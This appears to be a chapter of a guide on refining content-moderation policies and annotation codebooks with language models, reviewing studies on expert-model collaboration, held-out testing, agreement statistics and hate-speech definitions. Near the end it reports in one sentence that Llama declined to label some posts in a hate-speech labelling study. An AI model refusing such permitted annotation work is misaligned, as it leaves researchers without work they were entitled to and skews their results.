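The simplest way to write an edit is for one person to read some of the model's labels, change the instructions and read the new labels. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested how well this works without a labelled set to measure progress against. Twenty people, mostly graduate students, wrote prompts for GPT-4o to sort tweets about COVID into five levels of sentiment as they themselves would. Each person revised their prompt at least four times, then labelled 50 tweets by hand. The researchers scored every version of each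 person's prompt against that person's labels.

After four revisions, nine people's prompts were more accurate than at the start, ten were less accurate, and one was equally accurate. Average accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 55.3%, which is little evidence that the revisions helped overall. Changing the label on a single tweet moves a person's score by two percentage points, so some of the individual gains and losses may be chance.

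Participants who reviewed more labels did somewhat better. By the end of the session, six of the ten people who received 50 labelled tweets per round had improved, compared with three of the ten who received 10 tweets per round. Reading the model's explanations didn't seem to help. Two of the eight people who used them improved, compared with seven of the twelve who didn't. The people who used the explanations also agreed more with each other when they labelled tweets by hand (an average kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.19 for the others), which suggests that the model had influenced their judgment.

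The comparison involving explanations is shaky because the people who used them started with more accurate prompts (59% compared with 51%) and so had less room to improve. The researchers assigned people to see explanations at random, but two participants turned them off or never used them and so counted in the other group. Even so, the result is a reason for experts to record their own labels before reading a model's rationale, as they do when building a golden set.

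Sentiment is subjective, and these participants had no policy to apply, so experts editing a content policy may do better. But they face the same difficulty if they judge an edit by glancing at a few new labels. The researchers suggest labelling 50 to 100 items before starting.

### Giving experts different jobs

A September 2026 study, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, compared several ways of dividing the writing between experts and a model. It used a codebook for labelling what tutors do in maths lessons, such as giving a hint or praising a student's effort. The codebook had 29 labels, plus "none" for tutors' remarks that fitted none of them. Each label had an explanation, and the experts could add examples, borderline cases that did or didn't fit, and clear non-examples.

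Two education researchers with long experience teaching maths had written the first version by January 2026. They then spent six months labelling transcripts each week, discussing their disagreements and revising the codebook. In that time they agreed on labels for 4,032 remarks from 110 tutoring sessions, which became the test set.

For the experiment, He and colleagues went back to the January codebook. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 remarks that the experts had never labelled, from 165 other sessions. The researchers ranked the remarks by vote entropy, the measure of disagreement between models, and used contested ones to revise the codebook. GPT-5.6 Sol did the drafting, and the two experts contributed in three ways:

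- **Checking edits.** The model drafted revisions to every label from the contested remarks and the six models' reasons. The experts then approved, rejected or changed the drafts for 12 labels.
- **Answering questions.** The model looked for recurring ambiguities and wrote six questions about each of 12 labels. One asked what must be present for the label to apply, for example, and another asked where it stops and a neighbouring label begins. The experts answered all 72 questions without seeing any transcripts, and the model revised the codebook using their answers.
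- **Labelling disputed cases.** Each expert labelled 60 contested remarks in context and gave a reason for each label, without seeing the models' labels. The model then revised the 24 entries for labels that the experts had used.

The same six models labelled the test set under each codebook. Accuracy below is how often their combined label matched the experts', averaged over eight methods of combining the models' votes. The last three columns give weighted F1, which is the average of the labels' F1 scores with more weight on common labels. Each of these columns covers ten labels, grouped by how much the models had disagreed about them under the January codebook.

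| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | High disagreement | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January version | – | 53.4% | 0.295 | 0.546 | 0.660 |
| Model revises alone | None | 53.1% | 0.323 | 0.519 | 0.674 |
| Experts check edits, other labels unchanged | 53 minutes | 52.0% | 0.263 | 0.535 | 0.655 |
| Experts check edits, model revises other labels | 53 minutes | 53.7% | 0.346 | 0.517 | 0.678 |
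| Experts answer questions, best version | 179 minutes | 60.5% | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.674 |
| Experts label disputed cases with reasons | 169 minutes | 64.9% | 0.568 | 0.595 | 0.727 |
| Experts revise over six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% | 0.429 | 0.581 | 0.667 |

Labelling disputed cases produced the best codebook, 11.5 percentage points more accurate than the January version and 7.1 points more accurate than the version the experts had revised themselves. Most of the improvement came on the labels the models had disagreed on, where F1 nearly doubled. F1 rose by only 0.067 on the labels with little disagreement.

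A likely reason is that the drafting model could learn from the experts' decisions where to draw the lines. Contested remarks alone show that the codebook is unclear, but not which reading the experts want. In an earlier test, He and colleagues took 336 remarks on which the two experts had first disagreed, gave each expert's label to a separate copy of GPT-4o, and had the two copies debate. The copies reached the experts' eventual decision on only about half of the remarks. Without expert labels, two automatic methods for improving prompts both left the codebook less accurate than the January version on a separate test of 586 remarks.

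Checking a model's draft was less likely to supply the missing decisions than labelling remarks, which made the experts choose for themselves and explain why. They could change anything they disliked in a draft, but they were reacting to wording that already favoured one side, and a plausible sentence is easy to approve. One expert spent only about 26 minutes on six labels.

Answering questions helped less than labelling, and accuracy depended on how the model used the answers. With the answers alone, accuracy was 56.2%. Adding the contested remarks and the model's reasons gave 55.2%, while adding the model's summary of the ambiguities gave 58.0%. The best result, 60.5%, came when the model could also revise other labels that the experts had mentioned, which brought the number of revised entries to 25. The experts rated the questions at the top of the scale for mental effort and for revealing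 distinctions they hadn't considered. Questions could therefore be useful when a team is still deciding what its policy should cover.

### How far to trust the result

The gap between 64.9% and 57.8% is about 286 of the 4,032 test remarks, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The study's significance tests overstate the result because they compare eight ways of combining the same six models' labels. Each model labelled the test set only once per codebook.

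A bigger concern is that the experts already knew the task. They had finished the six-month revision before the experiment began, and had labelled the whole test set during it. When they explained their labels for 60 disputed remarks, they could draw on conventions they had settled over hundreds of hours, including some they had never written down. Three hours were enough to write that knowledge down, but nobody knows how well the method would work with experts who were still forming their views. The 300 hours, which each expert estimated afterwards, also included labelling thousands of remarks, so they covered more work than the method's three hours did.

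The three methods weren't tested under equal conditions either. The experts checked edits for one set of 12 labels, while a different set of 12 determined the questions and the disputed remarks. They always checked edits first, answered questions second and labelled last, with a week or two between tasks. One expert said the quality of their own responses changed as the work went on, so practice may have helped the labelling method. The number of entries the model could revise also varied, but this doesn't explain why labelling beat the best version of the questions, which changed one more entry.

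The drafting instructions also differed, which may have put the checking method at a disadvantage. In the codebook, a "near hit" is a similar remark that doesn't qualify for the label, and a "near miss" is a borderline one that does. The prompt for drafting edits seems to reverse the two. Under it, the model had to use remarks that most models had given the label as near hits, and invented remarks that failed one of the label's criteria as near misses. The same instructions appeared in the prompt behind the weakest of the four question-based codebooks, but not in the prompt for disputed cases, which also didn't allow invented examples. The experts could correct reversed entries while checking, but only for the 12 labels they reviewed.

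The test labels may understate how well the experts' final codebook works, because the two experts didn't update the labels they had agreed on when they later revised the codebook. If they decided in May that a certain kind of remark was a hint rather than a prompt for action, the remarks they had labelled in February kept the old label, and a model that followed the final codebook correctly would be marked wrong on them. He and colleagues don't report how many labels were out of date. The experts' reasons for the disputed cases also reflected their later understanding, so outdated labels probably lowered the score of the codebook based on those reasons too, though perhaps by less, because it kept more of the January wording.

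On the other hand, the final codebook had an advantage because the experts wrote it while discussing the remarks in the test set, so some of its rules probably fit those remarks unusually well. The researchers kept the test labels away from the model that drafted the other codebooks. Relabelling a random sample of the test set under the final codebook would show how much the outdated labels matter.

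The scoring also penalised some defensible answers. For 6.1% of the remarks, the experts accepted more than one label, but only the first they recorded counted as correct. This can't account for the whole gap of 7.1 percentage points, because it affected at most 6.1% of the remarks.

The comparison with the final codebook also mixes two differences. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the winning codebook from the experts' reasons, whereas the experts wrote the final one themselves, partly for their own use. Models may follow model-written text more easily. Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final codebook without any new information would have separated the two effects, but the study didn't test this. People also didn't label anything with the winning codebook, and He and colleagues acknowledge that wording suited to models may be harder for humans to use. That matters more for a content policy, which moderators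 have to apply and users have to understand.

The evidence that experts should decide cases before anyone drafts an edit is stronger than the evidence that a model writes better policies than experts do. The model-only revision and the checked revisions barely changed accuracy, while all four codebooks based on the experts' answers and the one based on their reasons improved on the January version. But all of this evidence comes from one project with two experts and 30 labels. Many content policies, by contrast, ask for a choice between two labels, and the people applying them may have no expert reasoning to draw on.

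### Dividing the work on a content policy

A content team can adopt the part of the method that needs few resources. The experts label the divergent cases and write their reasons before they see a draft or the model's explanation. A model then drafts the edit from those reasons, under rules like the ones He and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol. Every new criterion must come from something an expert wrote, and the model lists which reasons support each part of the entry it changed. The model leaves open any point the reasons don't settle.

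For the clause on dangerous activities, the experts' reasons would show that praising a climb isn't encouragement but explaining how to faint is. Without those reasons, the model would have to guess. If the model added "or to pay someone to do it" to the definition of "encourage", the reviewer would find that none of the experts' reasons supported the addition. Paying for stunts may well deserve a rule, but the policy's owner should decide that.

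GPT-5.6 Sol also had instructions to record any conflict between the experts' reasons in the codebook entry instead of choosing a side. In a content policy, such a conflict should go to the policy's owner before publication, because moderators can't enforce two conflicting rules. Before the owner approves the wording, a moderator who took no part in the discussion should try it on a few new posts, since a clause that works for the model may still confuse moderators.

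## Testing whether a rewrite worked

Running the model again on the cases the experts have just discussed nearly always makes a new clause look like a success. In the invented golden set, correcting the seven expert slips and settling the twelve cases covered by the three edits would raise agreement between the model and the experts from 85% to 94.5%. Pasting those twelve cases into the policy as examples would give the same figure, so the team has to test the edits on held-out cases.

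Choosing the best-scoring of several drafts also favours drafts that scored well by luck, which Fang and colleagues call the winner's curse. Suppose five drafts would each match the experts on 85% of a platform's posts, and the team scores each draft on a different random sample of 50 posts. The best of the five will score about 91% on average. Scoring all five on the same posts reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Fang and colleagues therefore divide the labelled cases into three parts: 10–20% for writing drafts, 40–60% for choosing between them and 20–30% for scoring the chosen draft. A team with only one draft can skip the part for choosing.

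Teams often test much less thoroughly. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) interviewed five people who build applications on language models. One described three developers trying about 100 queries in sessions of an hour or two, then finalizing the instructions if the results looked good. Another could arrange human review only about once a month.

### A fair comparison

A fair test uses the held-out set and changes nothing but the policy text:

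1. The team freezes the new text and writes down what result would count as success.
2. The experts label the held-out cases under the new text, without seeing the model's labels or rationales, or the labels they gave under the old text.
3. The same version of the model labels the cases under both texts, with the same settings and five runs per text. The team reruns the old text instead of reusing stored labels, in case the vendor has updated the model.
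4. For each text, the team compares the model's most common label on each case with the experts' label under that text.

The experts have to relabel because an edit can change what the policy allows. If the new clause permits a video that the old one banned, a model that applies the new clause correctly will be marked wrong against the old label. A study of tutoring by He and colleagues had this problem because its test labels predated the final codebook.

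Running the model once more with the old text and once with a paraphrase of it shows how many labels change for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Case as Judge* (2026), which proposes moderating posts by comparing them with past cases, warns that even minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions on unchanged content. If the paraphrase alone creates eight new disagreements, nine after the real edit is about what rewording would produce anyway.

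### Resolved, persistent and new disagreements

Suppose the held-out set also contains 200 cases, and under the old text it has the same counts as the earlier example, with 30 disagreements. After the edits, the cases divide like this:

| | Agree under new text | Disagree under new text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed under old text | 161 | 9 (new) | 170 |
| Disagreed under old text | 18 (resolved) | 12 (persistent) | 30 |
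| Total | 179 | 21 | 200 |

Agreement has risen from 85% to 89.5%, a net gain of nine cases. But 27 cases changed, and the new disagreements may be worse than the ones they replaced. Suppose the experts gave every case the same label as before, so that only the model's labels changed:

| | Before | Resolved | New | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model marks the post as violating | 20 | 14 | 2 | 8 |
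| Only the experts mark the post as violating | 10 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 9 | 21 |

The clearer exception for quoted slurs has stopped the model from flagging many posts that condemn hate. But the model now also allows seven posts that repeat a slur approvingly and add a token "how awful", so the number of violations it misses has risen from 10 to 13, even though overall agreement has improved. The team should report the resolved, persistent and new disagreements alongside the agreement percentage, and count wrongly flagged posts separately from missed violations. Because model runs cost little, the team can also remove one edit at a time and rerun the policy to find which one caused the new misses.

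New disagreements also appear in real tests. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had models mark disease names in biomedical abstracts, compare their labels with expert ones, and revise the guidelines. In one run, GPT-5 often missed conditions that appeared in lists, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". A new rule about lists cut one group of missed conditions from seven to one, and five errors of a different kind also disappeared. But the model began to mark "copper accumulation" as a disease, which it had correctly left unmarked before.

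Those counts come from the ten abstracts that Kim and colleagues used to revise the guidelines. On 100 other abstracts from each of three collections, the revisions raised F1 in all nine combinations of model and collection, but only by 0.008 to 0.054. Four of the gains were statistically significant at the 5% level in one-sided tests, which test only for improvement. Doubling the p-values to approximate two-sided tests would leave only one significant gain.

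### McNemar's test

McNemar's test helps a team judge whether a gain could be chance. It ignores the 173 cases on which nothing changed, because they don't show whether the new text is better or worse. If the edit had no overall effect, each of the other 27 cases would be as likely to change for the worse as for the better, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 27 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 9:

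p = 2 × [C(27,0) + C(27,1) + … + C(27,9)] / 2²⁷ ≈ 0.12

Here C(27,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 27 cases, and the doubling covers uneven splits in either direction. An edit with no overall effect would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. Researchers usually call a result significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, so this one is inconclusive. The edit may still have helped, since the 95% interval for the change in agreement runs from a loss of about 0.5 percentage points to a gain of about 9.5.

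The new disagreements weaken the result. If the edit had resolved nine cases and created no new disagreements, agreement would still have risen to 89.5%, but p would have been about 0.004. A larger held-out set would also help. With 400 cases and the same rates, there would be 36 resolved cases and 18 new disagreements, and p would be about 0.02.

The calculation above uses the exact version of the test, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found too conservative in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They calculated each version's false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the exact test's rate averaged 2% and never exceeded 3.7%, so it also misses more real effects than necessary. They recommend the mid-p version, whose rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. It subtracts the probability of getting exactly the observed split from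 the exact p-value. Here that probability is 0.035, so p falls from 0.122 to 0.087. The team should choose a version before it sees the results.

Both versions assume that the cases are independent. If six of the 18 resolved posts are copies of one meme, they should count as one case. The split is then 13 to 9, and p rises to about 0.52.

### Kappa when violations are rare

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, rises from 0.63 to 0.71 in this example. The comparison is fair because the cases and the expert labels are the same both times, but it would not be fair between sets with different shares of violations. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives two examples in which two raters agree on 85% of cases. Kappa is 0.70 when both raters say "yes" about half the time, but 0.32 when they say it 85% and 90% of the time, because chance agreement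 rises from 50% to 78%.

The first two columns below show the original 200-case example and its variant with only five violations that the model and the expert both recognise. The third column also has few violations, but the model makes each kind of error at the same rate as in the first.

| | Original example | Few violations, same disagreements | Few violations, same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
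| Both mark as violating | 40 | 5 | 4 |
| Both mark as allowed | 130 | 165 | 169 |
| Only the expert marks as violating | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Only the model marks as violating | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% | 86.5% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| PABAK | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

The low kappa in the second column reflects poor labeling, since the model catches only five of the expert's 15 violations. In the third column, the model catches 80% of violations and clears about 87% of allowed posts, the same rates as in the original example, yet kappa is still only 0.19. A low kappa can therefore mean either that the model labels badly or only that violations are rare, and the team needs the four counts to tell which.

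To deal with this, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out and reports raw agreement with two alternatives: PABAK, which is twice the raw agreement, minus one, and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that penalises lopsided labels less. Both are poor replacements for kappa when a policy is meant to catch rare violations, because PABAK is the same in the first two columns and AC1 is higher in the second, even though the model misses two-thirds of the violations there.

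*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of violations that the model catches and the share of allowed posts that it clears. This measure falls in the second column and stays the same in the third, as it should. It treats the expert labels as correct, which isn't entirely true, but it is the best single figure in the table for comparing sets with different shares of violations. It is unreliable when a set has few violations. The third column has only five, so missing one more would lower the score from 0.83 to 0.73.

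### When higher agreement misleads

Even a large and statistically significant gain may not mean the policy has improved, because the new clause may simply suit the model the team used to refine it. Chakrabarti and colleagues revised their policies to make them easier for SafetyKit, their GPT-4-based tool, to interpret accurately. That is reasonable if only SafetyKit will apply the policy, but wording that works for GPT-4 may confuse another model or a person.

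Testing the clause on a second model is an easy first check. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) did this with policies that an AI system had drafted using web research. Compared with the basic information the system started from, the drafts raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for Llama 3.1 8B and by about half as much, from 0.810 to 0.831, for Qwen2.5 7B. A rewrite can also help one model and hurt another. In a pilot by Kim and colleagues, refined guidelines raised F1 from 0.156 to 0.232 for one version of Google's Gemma 3 and lowered it from 0.256 to 0.218 for a larger one.

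Two models may share biases, so human moderators who did not write the policy should also test the rewrite. The team can randomly assign each moderator either the old text or the new one, because moderators who used both might remember their earlier labels. If the model agrees with the experts more often under the new text but the moderators don't, the new wording belongs in the model's prompt, and the policy needs a different edit.

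A model can also match the experts without relying on the clause, because its training already leads it to the same answer. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that when two clear policies require opposite labels for the same post, a model can get both right only by following the text. A team can therefore check whether the model relies on the clause by reversing it and running the cases again. If the clause allows quoting a slur to condemn it, the reversed version bans such quotations. If the model still allows them, the clause doesn't produce the agreement.

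Another possibility is that the experts have moved towards the model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions influence human labels in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Some labelled quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 without help, while others first saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

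Crowdworkers may be easier to influence than experts, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. But experts who refine a policy may read the model's rationales for weeks, so hiding its labels during the final test doesn't fully protect them from its influence. Lee and Kahng's experiment has a similar weakness. Sixteen participants, recruited through university mailing lists, wrote moderation instructions both with a plain editor and with a system that suggested difficult cases, reasons for errors, and revisions. After each task, they labelled 20 held-out comments. The model matched their labels better when they had used the system (average F1 of 0.69) than when they had used the editor (0.56). Some of that gain may have come from participants adopting the system's suggestions as their own views.

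To check for drift, the team can count how often each side changed its label. With only two labels, a disagreement is resolved only when exactly one side changes its label. In the held-out example, the model changed its label in all 18 resolved cases. If the experts had changed theirs in 12 of the 18, the team should have asked an expert who had never seen the model's output to label those 12.

The new text may also be easier to apply because it no longer expresses the intended rule. "Remove every post that contains a slur" would end most arguments about quotation, but it would also remove posts by people reporting abuse they had received. Agreement between the model and the experts can't reveal this problem, because both are following the new text. To catch it, the policy's owner can decide what should happen to about 40 posts before anyone drafts the edit. The experts then label those posts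 under the new text, and any difference from the owner's decisions shows where the text differs from the intended rule. The owner should also review every held-out case on which the experts' label changed under the new text.

Finally, the gain may come entirely from easy cases. Suppose 40 of the 200 held-out cases are boundary cases, and 18 of the original 30 disagreements are among them. If the edit leaves 18 disagreements there and reduces the other 12 to three, overall agreement still rises from 85% to 89.5%. But agreement on the boundary cases stays at 55%, so the edit hasn't clarified the boundary the experts were arguing about.

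Scoring borderline and clear cases separately shows how a rewrite affects each group. Lee and Kahng's held-out sets, for example, each contained eight borderline comments and 12 clear ones. The team has to choose the borderline cases before the test, perhaps by taking those on which two experts first disagreed. If it chooses them after seeing the model's mistakes, it will be defining hard cases as the ones the model got wrong. Results for each category of content are useful too. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, the largest gains were in subjective categories such as violence, harassment and self-harm. F1 for sexual content changed by no more than 0.01, which suggests that the longer policies did little harm where the rules were already clear.

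### When to stop

OpenAI's workflow ends when the experts are satisfied, so a team can easily stop too early or keep editing for too long. A better rule is to stop when the model agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with each other. Fang and colleagues recommend setting this target in advance. In their example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise had an agreement score above 0.85, so they expected a similar score from the model. Kim and colleagues set a target F1 of 0.9 after finding published human agreement rates of roughly 87% to 97% for their three collections.

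For a fair comparison, the experts have to label independently under the new text, and the team has to compare the model with each expert's first labels. If the experts match each other on 91% of cases and the model matches each of them on 89%, further editing can't achieve much. But if the experts match each other on only 70%, a model that also reaches 70% is no reason to stop editing, because the clause may still be too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

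The team can also stop when new edits no longer improve agreement on held-out cases. Lee and Kahng simulated eight rounds of revision, using fixed rules in place of human judgment. Average accuracy on held-out comments rose from 0.408 to 0.517 after one round and 0.570 after four, but only to 0.588 after eight. They think the remaining errors were mostly near subtle policy boundaries. Kim and colleagues stop as soon as a revision brings no gain and discard that revision, though they admit that ten documents are too few for a stable decision. Waiting for two rounds without a gain before stopping is safer. A round whose result isn't statistically significant, such as 18 to 9, doesn't count as a round without a gain.

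Each test should use fresh cases. Once the experts read the seven new misses to repair the exception for quoted slurs, those cases become part of the refinement set and can't provide an independent test of the repair. They are still useful for checking that later edits don't bring back old problems. Lee and Kahng's system does this by running every revision on all the cases its user has collected. The edit looks promising in the held-out example, but the team should fix the new misses and test the clause again before publishing it.

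Editing should also stop when the remaining disagreements are about values. Suppose most of the 21 remaining cases are posts in which people use a slur about their own group. Some experts want to protect reclaimed language, while others want a rule that moderators can apply without guessing whether the poster belongs to the group. Better wording can't satisfy both, so the policy's owner has to choose.

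## Whether added definitions raise agreement

Most policy edits made after reviewing cases where model and expert labels disagree add text, usually a definition. A new definition can change labels, make labellers agree more often, or bring labels closer to what the policy's owner wants, and it can do one of these without the others. For example, if a policy defined "dangerous activities" as all sport, moderators would remove many more posts and would probably agree about them, but the owner would be unlikely to want every football video removed. A definition can also raise agreement between people without raising agreement between a model and experts.

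### A short definition for people

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested a short definition of hate speech during the European refugee crisis. They collected German tweets with hashtags that people could use as insults, and 56 people answered a survey about 20 of them. Participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

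Twenty-five randomly chosen participants read Twitter's rule on hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, while the other 31 relied on their own idea of hate speech. The rule banned promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, because of characteristics such as race, national origin or religious affiliation.

| | With definition | Without definition | p-value |
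|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | 0.26 |
| Tweets participants would ban | 32.6% | 17.6% | 0.01 |
| Average offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

The definition nearly doubled the share of tweets that people wanted to ban, but it didn't consistently raise agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups, below the usual minimum of about 0.66 for even tentative conclusions. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the low agreement, because six of the researchers, who knew the published definitions, reached an alpha of only 0.38 when they labelled the larger collection in pairs.

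Participants who saw the definition gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions in only 18 of 500 instances. Ross and colleagues concluded that these participants had partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. A simpler explanation is that the definition was itself a rule about what Twitter bans, so anyone who decided that a tweet met it had more or less answered the ban question too. Participants without the definition could consider a tweet hate speech and still want Twitter to leave it up, and many evidently did.

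The definition also made little difference to which tweets people considered hateful. Across the 20 tweets, the shares of people choosing "hate speech" in the two groups had a correlation of 0.895. One reason may be that Twitter's list, like the one in OpenAI's definition of hate, didn't mention refugees. It is also unclear under the rule whether a sweeping generalisation counts as an attack, such as the claim Ross and colleagues cite that refugees "will live off our money".

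With only 20 tweets, the study could have missed a small gain in agreement, but it is better evidence that a short definition doesn't produce a large gain.

### Detailed guidelines for people

Röttger and colleagues found a large gain in agreement when they gave people much more detailed instructions. They randomly assigned 60 UK crowdworkers to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

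| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition described hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. The people who used it agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinion did, and the two sets of people didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their personal views.

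The gain can be expressed as the number of dissenters among 20 people judging one post. Raw agreement of 73.9% corresponds to about three dissenters, since 3 × 17 = 51 of the 190 possible pairs would disagree, or about 27%. One dissenter would give 90% agreement, so the typical post had fewer than one dissenter under the detailed guidelines.

People with the detailed guidelines agreed more because they mostly gave the rarer label to the same posts, not because they all moved towards one label. Chance agreement can be calculated from raw agreement and kappa as (raw agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa). For the detailed guidelines this is (0.937 − 0.78)/0.22, or about 0.71, which implies that people used the rarer label about 17% of the time. The same calculation gives about 20% for each of the other groups, so all the groups used that label at similar rates, assuming it was the same label in each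 group.

Röttger and colleagues used unusually hard posts. They took them from an older collection in which three people had labelled each post, and kept only those that had split the labellers two to one. Half had a final label of hateful and half not hateful. On ordinary posts, agreement would probably start higher, leaving guidelines less room to improve it. Disputed posts are the right test for refining a policy, because cases that everyone already labels the same way don't need a new clause.

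### What the two experiments leave open

The experiments are consistent, since both found that a definition of a sentence or two left people almost as divided as before, and only one tested anything longer. It is harder to establish why the longer guidelines worked, because they differed from the short definition in several ways. Röttger and colleagues recommend that guidelines explain how to decide between labels and give examples of those decisions, so any gain could come from the decision rules, the examples or the greater length.

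The instructions differed too. People given the detailed guidelines also read that the researchers wanted objective judgments and that they should try to disregard their own feelings about a post. The published prompt for the short definition doesn't include this. Some of the difference between 0.15 and 0.78 may therefore come from telling people to set their opinions aside, which can be done in one sentence without new definitions.

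Four groups of moderators would be enough to separate the effect of the detailed guidelines from the effect of the line about setting feelings aside. Two groups would get the short definition and two would get the guidelines, with only one group in each pair reading the extra line. If agreement stayed low with the short definition and the extra line, the guidelines themselves would explain the higher agreement. A fifth group could use the guidelines without the examples.

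Nakamura and colleagues' clearer codebook raised agreement between people labelling the same texts, which is some evidence that a codebook's wording matters. But those people had written the codebook themselves, so newcomers might gain less from it.

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, offer a useful account of what a short definition omits. Drawing on law and social science, they list five things that anyone defining hate speech has to decide:

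- which groups count as targets
- whether dominant groups count too
- whether it matters who is speaking
- what kind of negative reference to the group is required
- what consequences the speech must threaten to have

The short definition in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues settles the fourth point reasonably well, because it limits hate speech to abuse of people for belonging to a protected group. "They should lock you up" is a threat, but it counts as hate speech only if something, such as a slur, connects it to the target's group. The definition barely covers the other points. It gives women as an example of a protected group but doesn't mention men, and it has no rule for people who use a slur about their own group, so twenty labellers can answer those questions in many ways. Khurana and colleagues argue that a clear definition can limit subjectivity to borderline cases, though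 no definition removes it, since even courts struggle to interpret hate speech consistently.

### Models that go by the name of the label

A model may label cases by the usual meaning of "protest" or "hate" that it learned in training, regardless of the policy's definition. This difficulty is less obvious with people. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point to two projects that define protests differently, only one of which includes rallies in support of a person or cause. A model that ignored both definitions would give the same labels for both projects, and improving either definition would not change those labels.

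Halterman and Keith tested whether two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, follow a codebook for classifying political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. In one test, they added a note that a category didn't apply if the document discussed an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. A model that follows the codebook should drop the category only when both additions are present. Both models did poorly across the four combinations of including or omitting each addition. They also labelled less accurately when the researchers replaced the category names with meaningless ones such as "LABEL_1", or swapped the names between definitions.

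With the full codebook, Mistral had a weighted F1 of 0.53, and removing parts generally lowered the score. The most awkward result is that once most of the codebook was gone, Mistral did better with the category names alone than with the names and their definitions. Halterman and Keith read this as a possible sign that the model is not fully following the definitions.

The model's output supported that suspicion. Mistral classified a party manifesto's statement in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. Mistral also seemed to choose some labels because a word in the label appeared in the text. For example, it labelled an event whose description had the word "rally" in the first sentence as a rally, though the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

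Codebook layout also mattered. Halterman and Keith rearranged three codebooks into separate parts for the label, the definition, clarifications of what does and doesn't count, and any examples. The table shows weighted F1 against the human labels, along with the score from always choosing the most common category.

| Codebook | Llama: original | Llama: rearranged | Mistral: original | Mistral: rearranged | Most common category |
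|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| US protests | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Party manifestos | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

With the original protest codebook, neither model did better than giving every event the same label. Rearranging the codebook raised the two models' F1 scores by 0.13 and 0.14, but rearranging the manifesto codebook, which has 142 categories, hardly helped. A team that adds a definition and tidies the layout in the same edit therefore can't tell which change helped. It should first put the old text into the new layout and use that version as the baseline.

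These models are small and old, and Halterman and Keith expected newer ones to beat their scores quickly, but their tests are still worth running. To check whether a current model uses a policy's definition of hate or its own, a team can replace the label "hate" with "category 4" and run the cases again. If many of the model's decisions change, it was relying partly on the name, and editing the definition may have less effect than the team expects.

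### The same posts under different definitions

*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) compared whole definitions instead of deleting parts of one. Three small models labelled 500 posts from the social network Gab, half of which people had labelled as hateful, under each of three definitions: a short one from a dictionary, a fuller one from the project that collected the posts, and the most detailed, from Macedonian Wikipedia.

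| F1 against human labels | Dictionary | Gab project | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Switching between any two of the definitions changed Llama's labels on 48 to 54 of the 500 posts, or about 10%. But the longest definition gave Llama its best score and Mistral its worst, and the choice of definition made little difference to Phi. The smaller differences may well be due to chance. Refusals also affect the comparison, because Llama declined to label 5% of the posts under the dictionary definition and 1% under the Wikipedia one, and the researchers counted each refusal as "not hateful".

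Llama matched the human labels better under the Wikipedia definition than under the labelling project's own definition. The extra posts it caught often expressed hostility to liberals, communists or undocumented migrants. So a model can agree more closely with a set of labels while following a different definition from the one behind them. A team that borrows a definition because it raises agreement with old labels may adopt rules that its policy's owner never approved.

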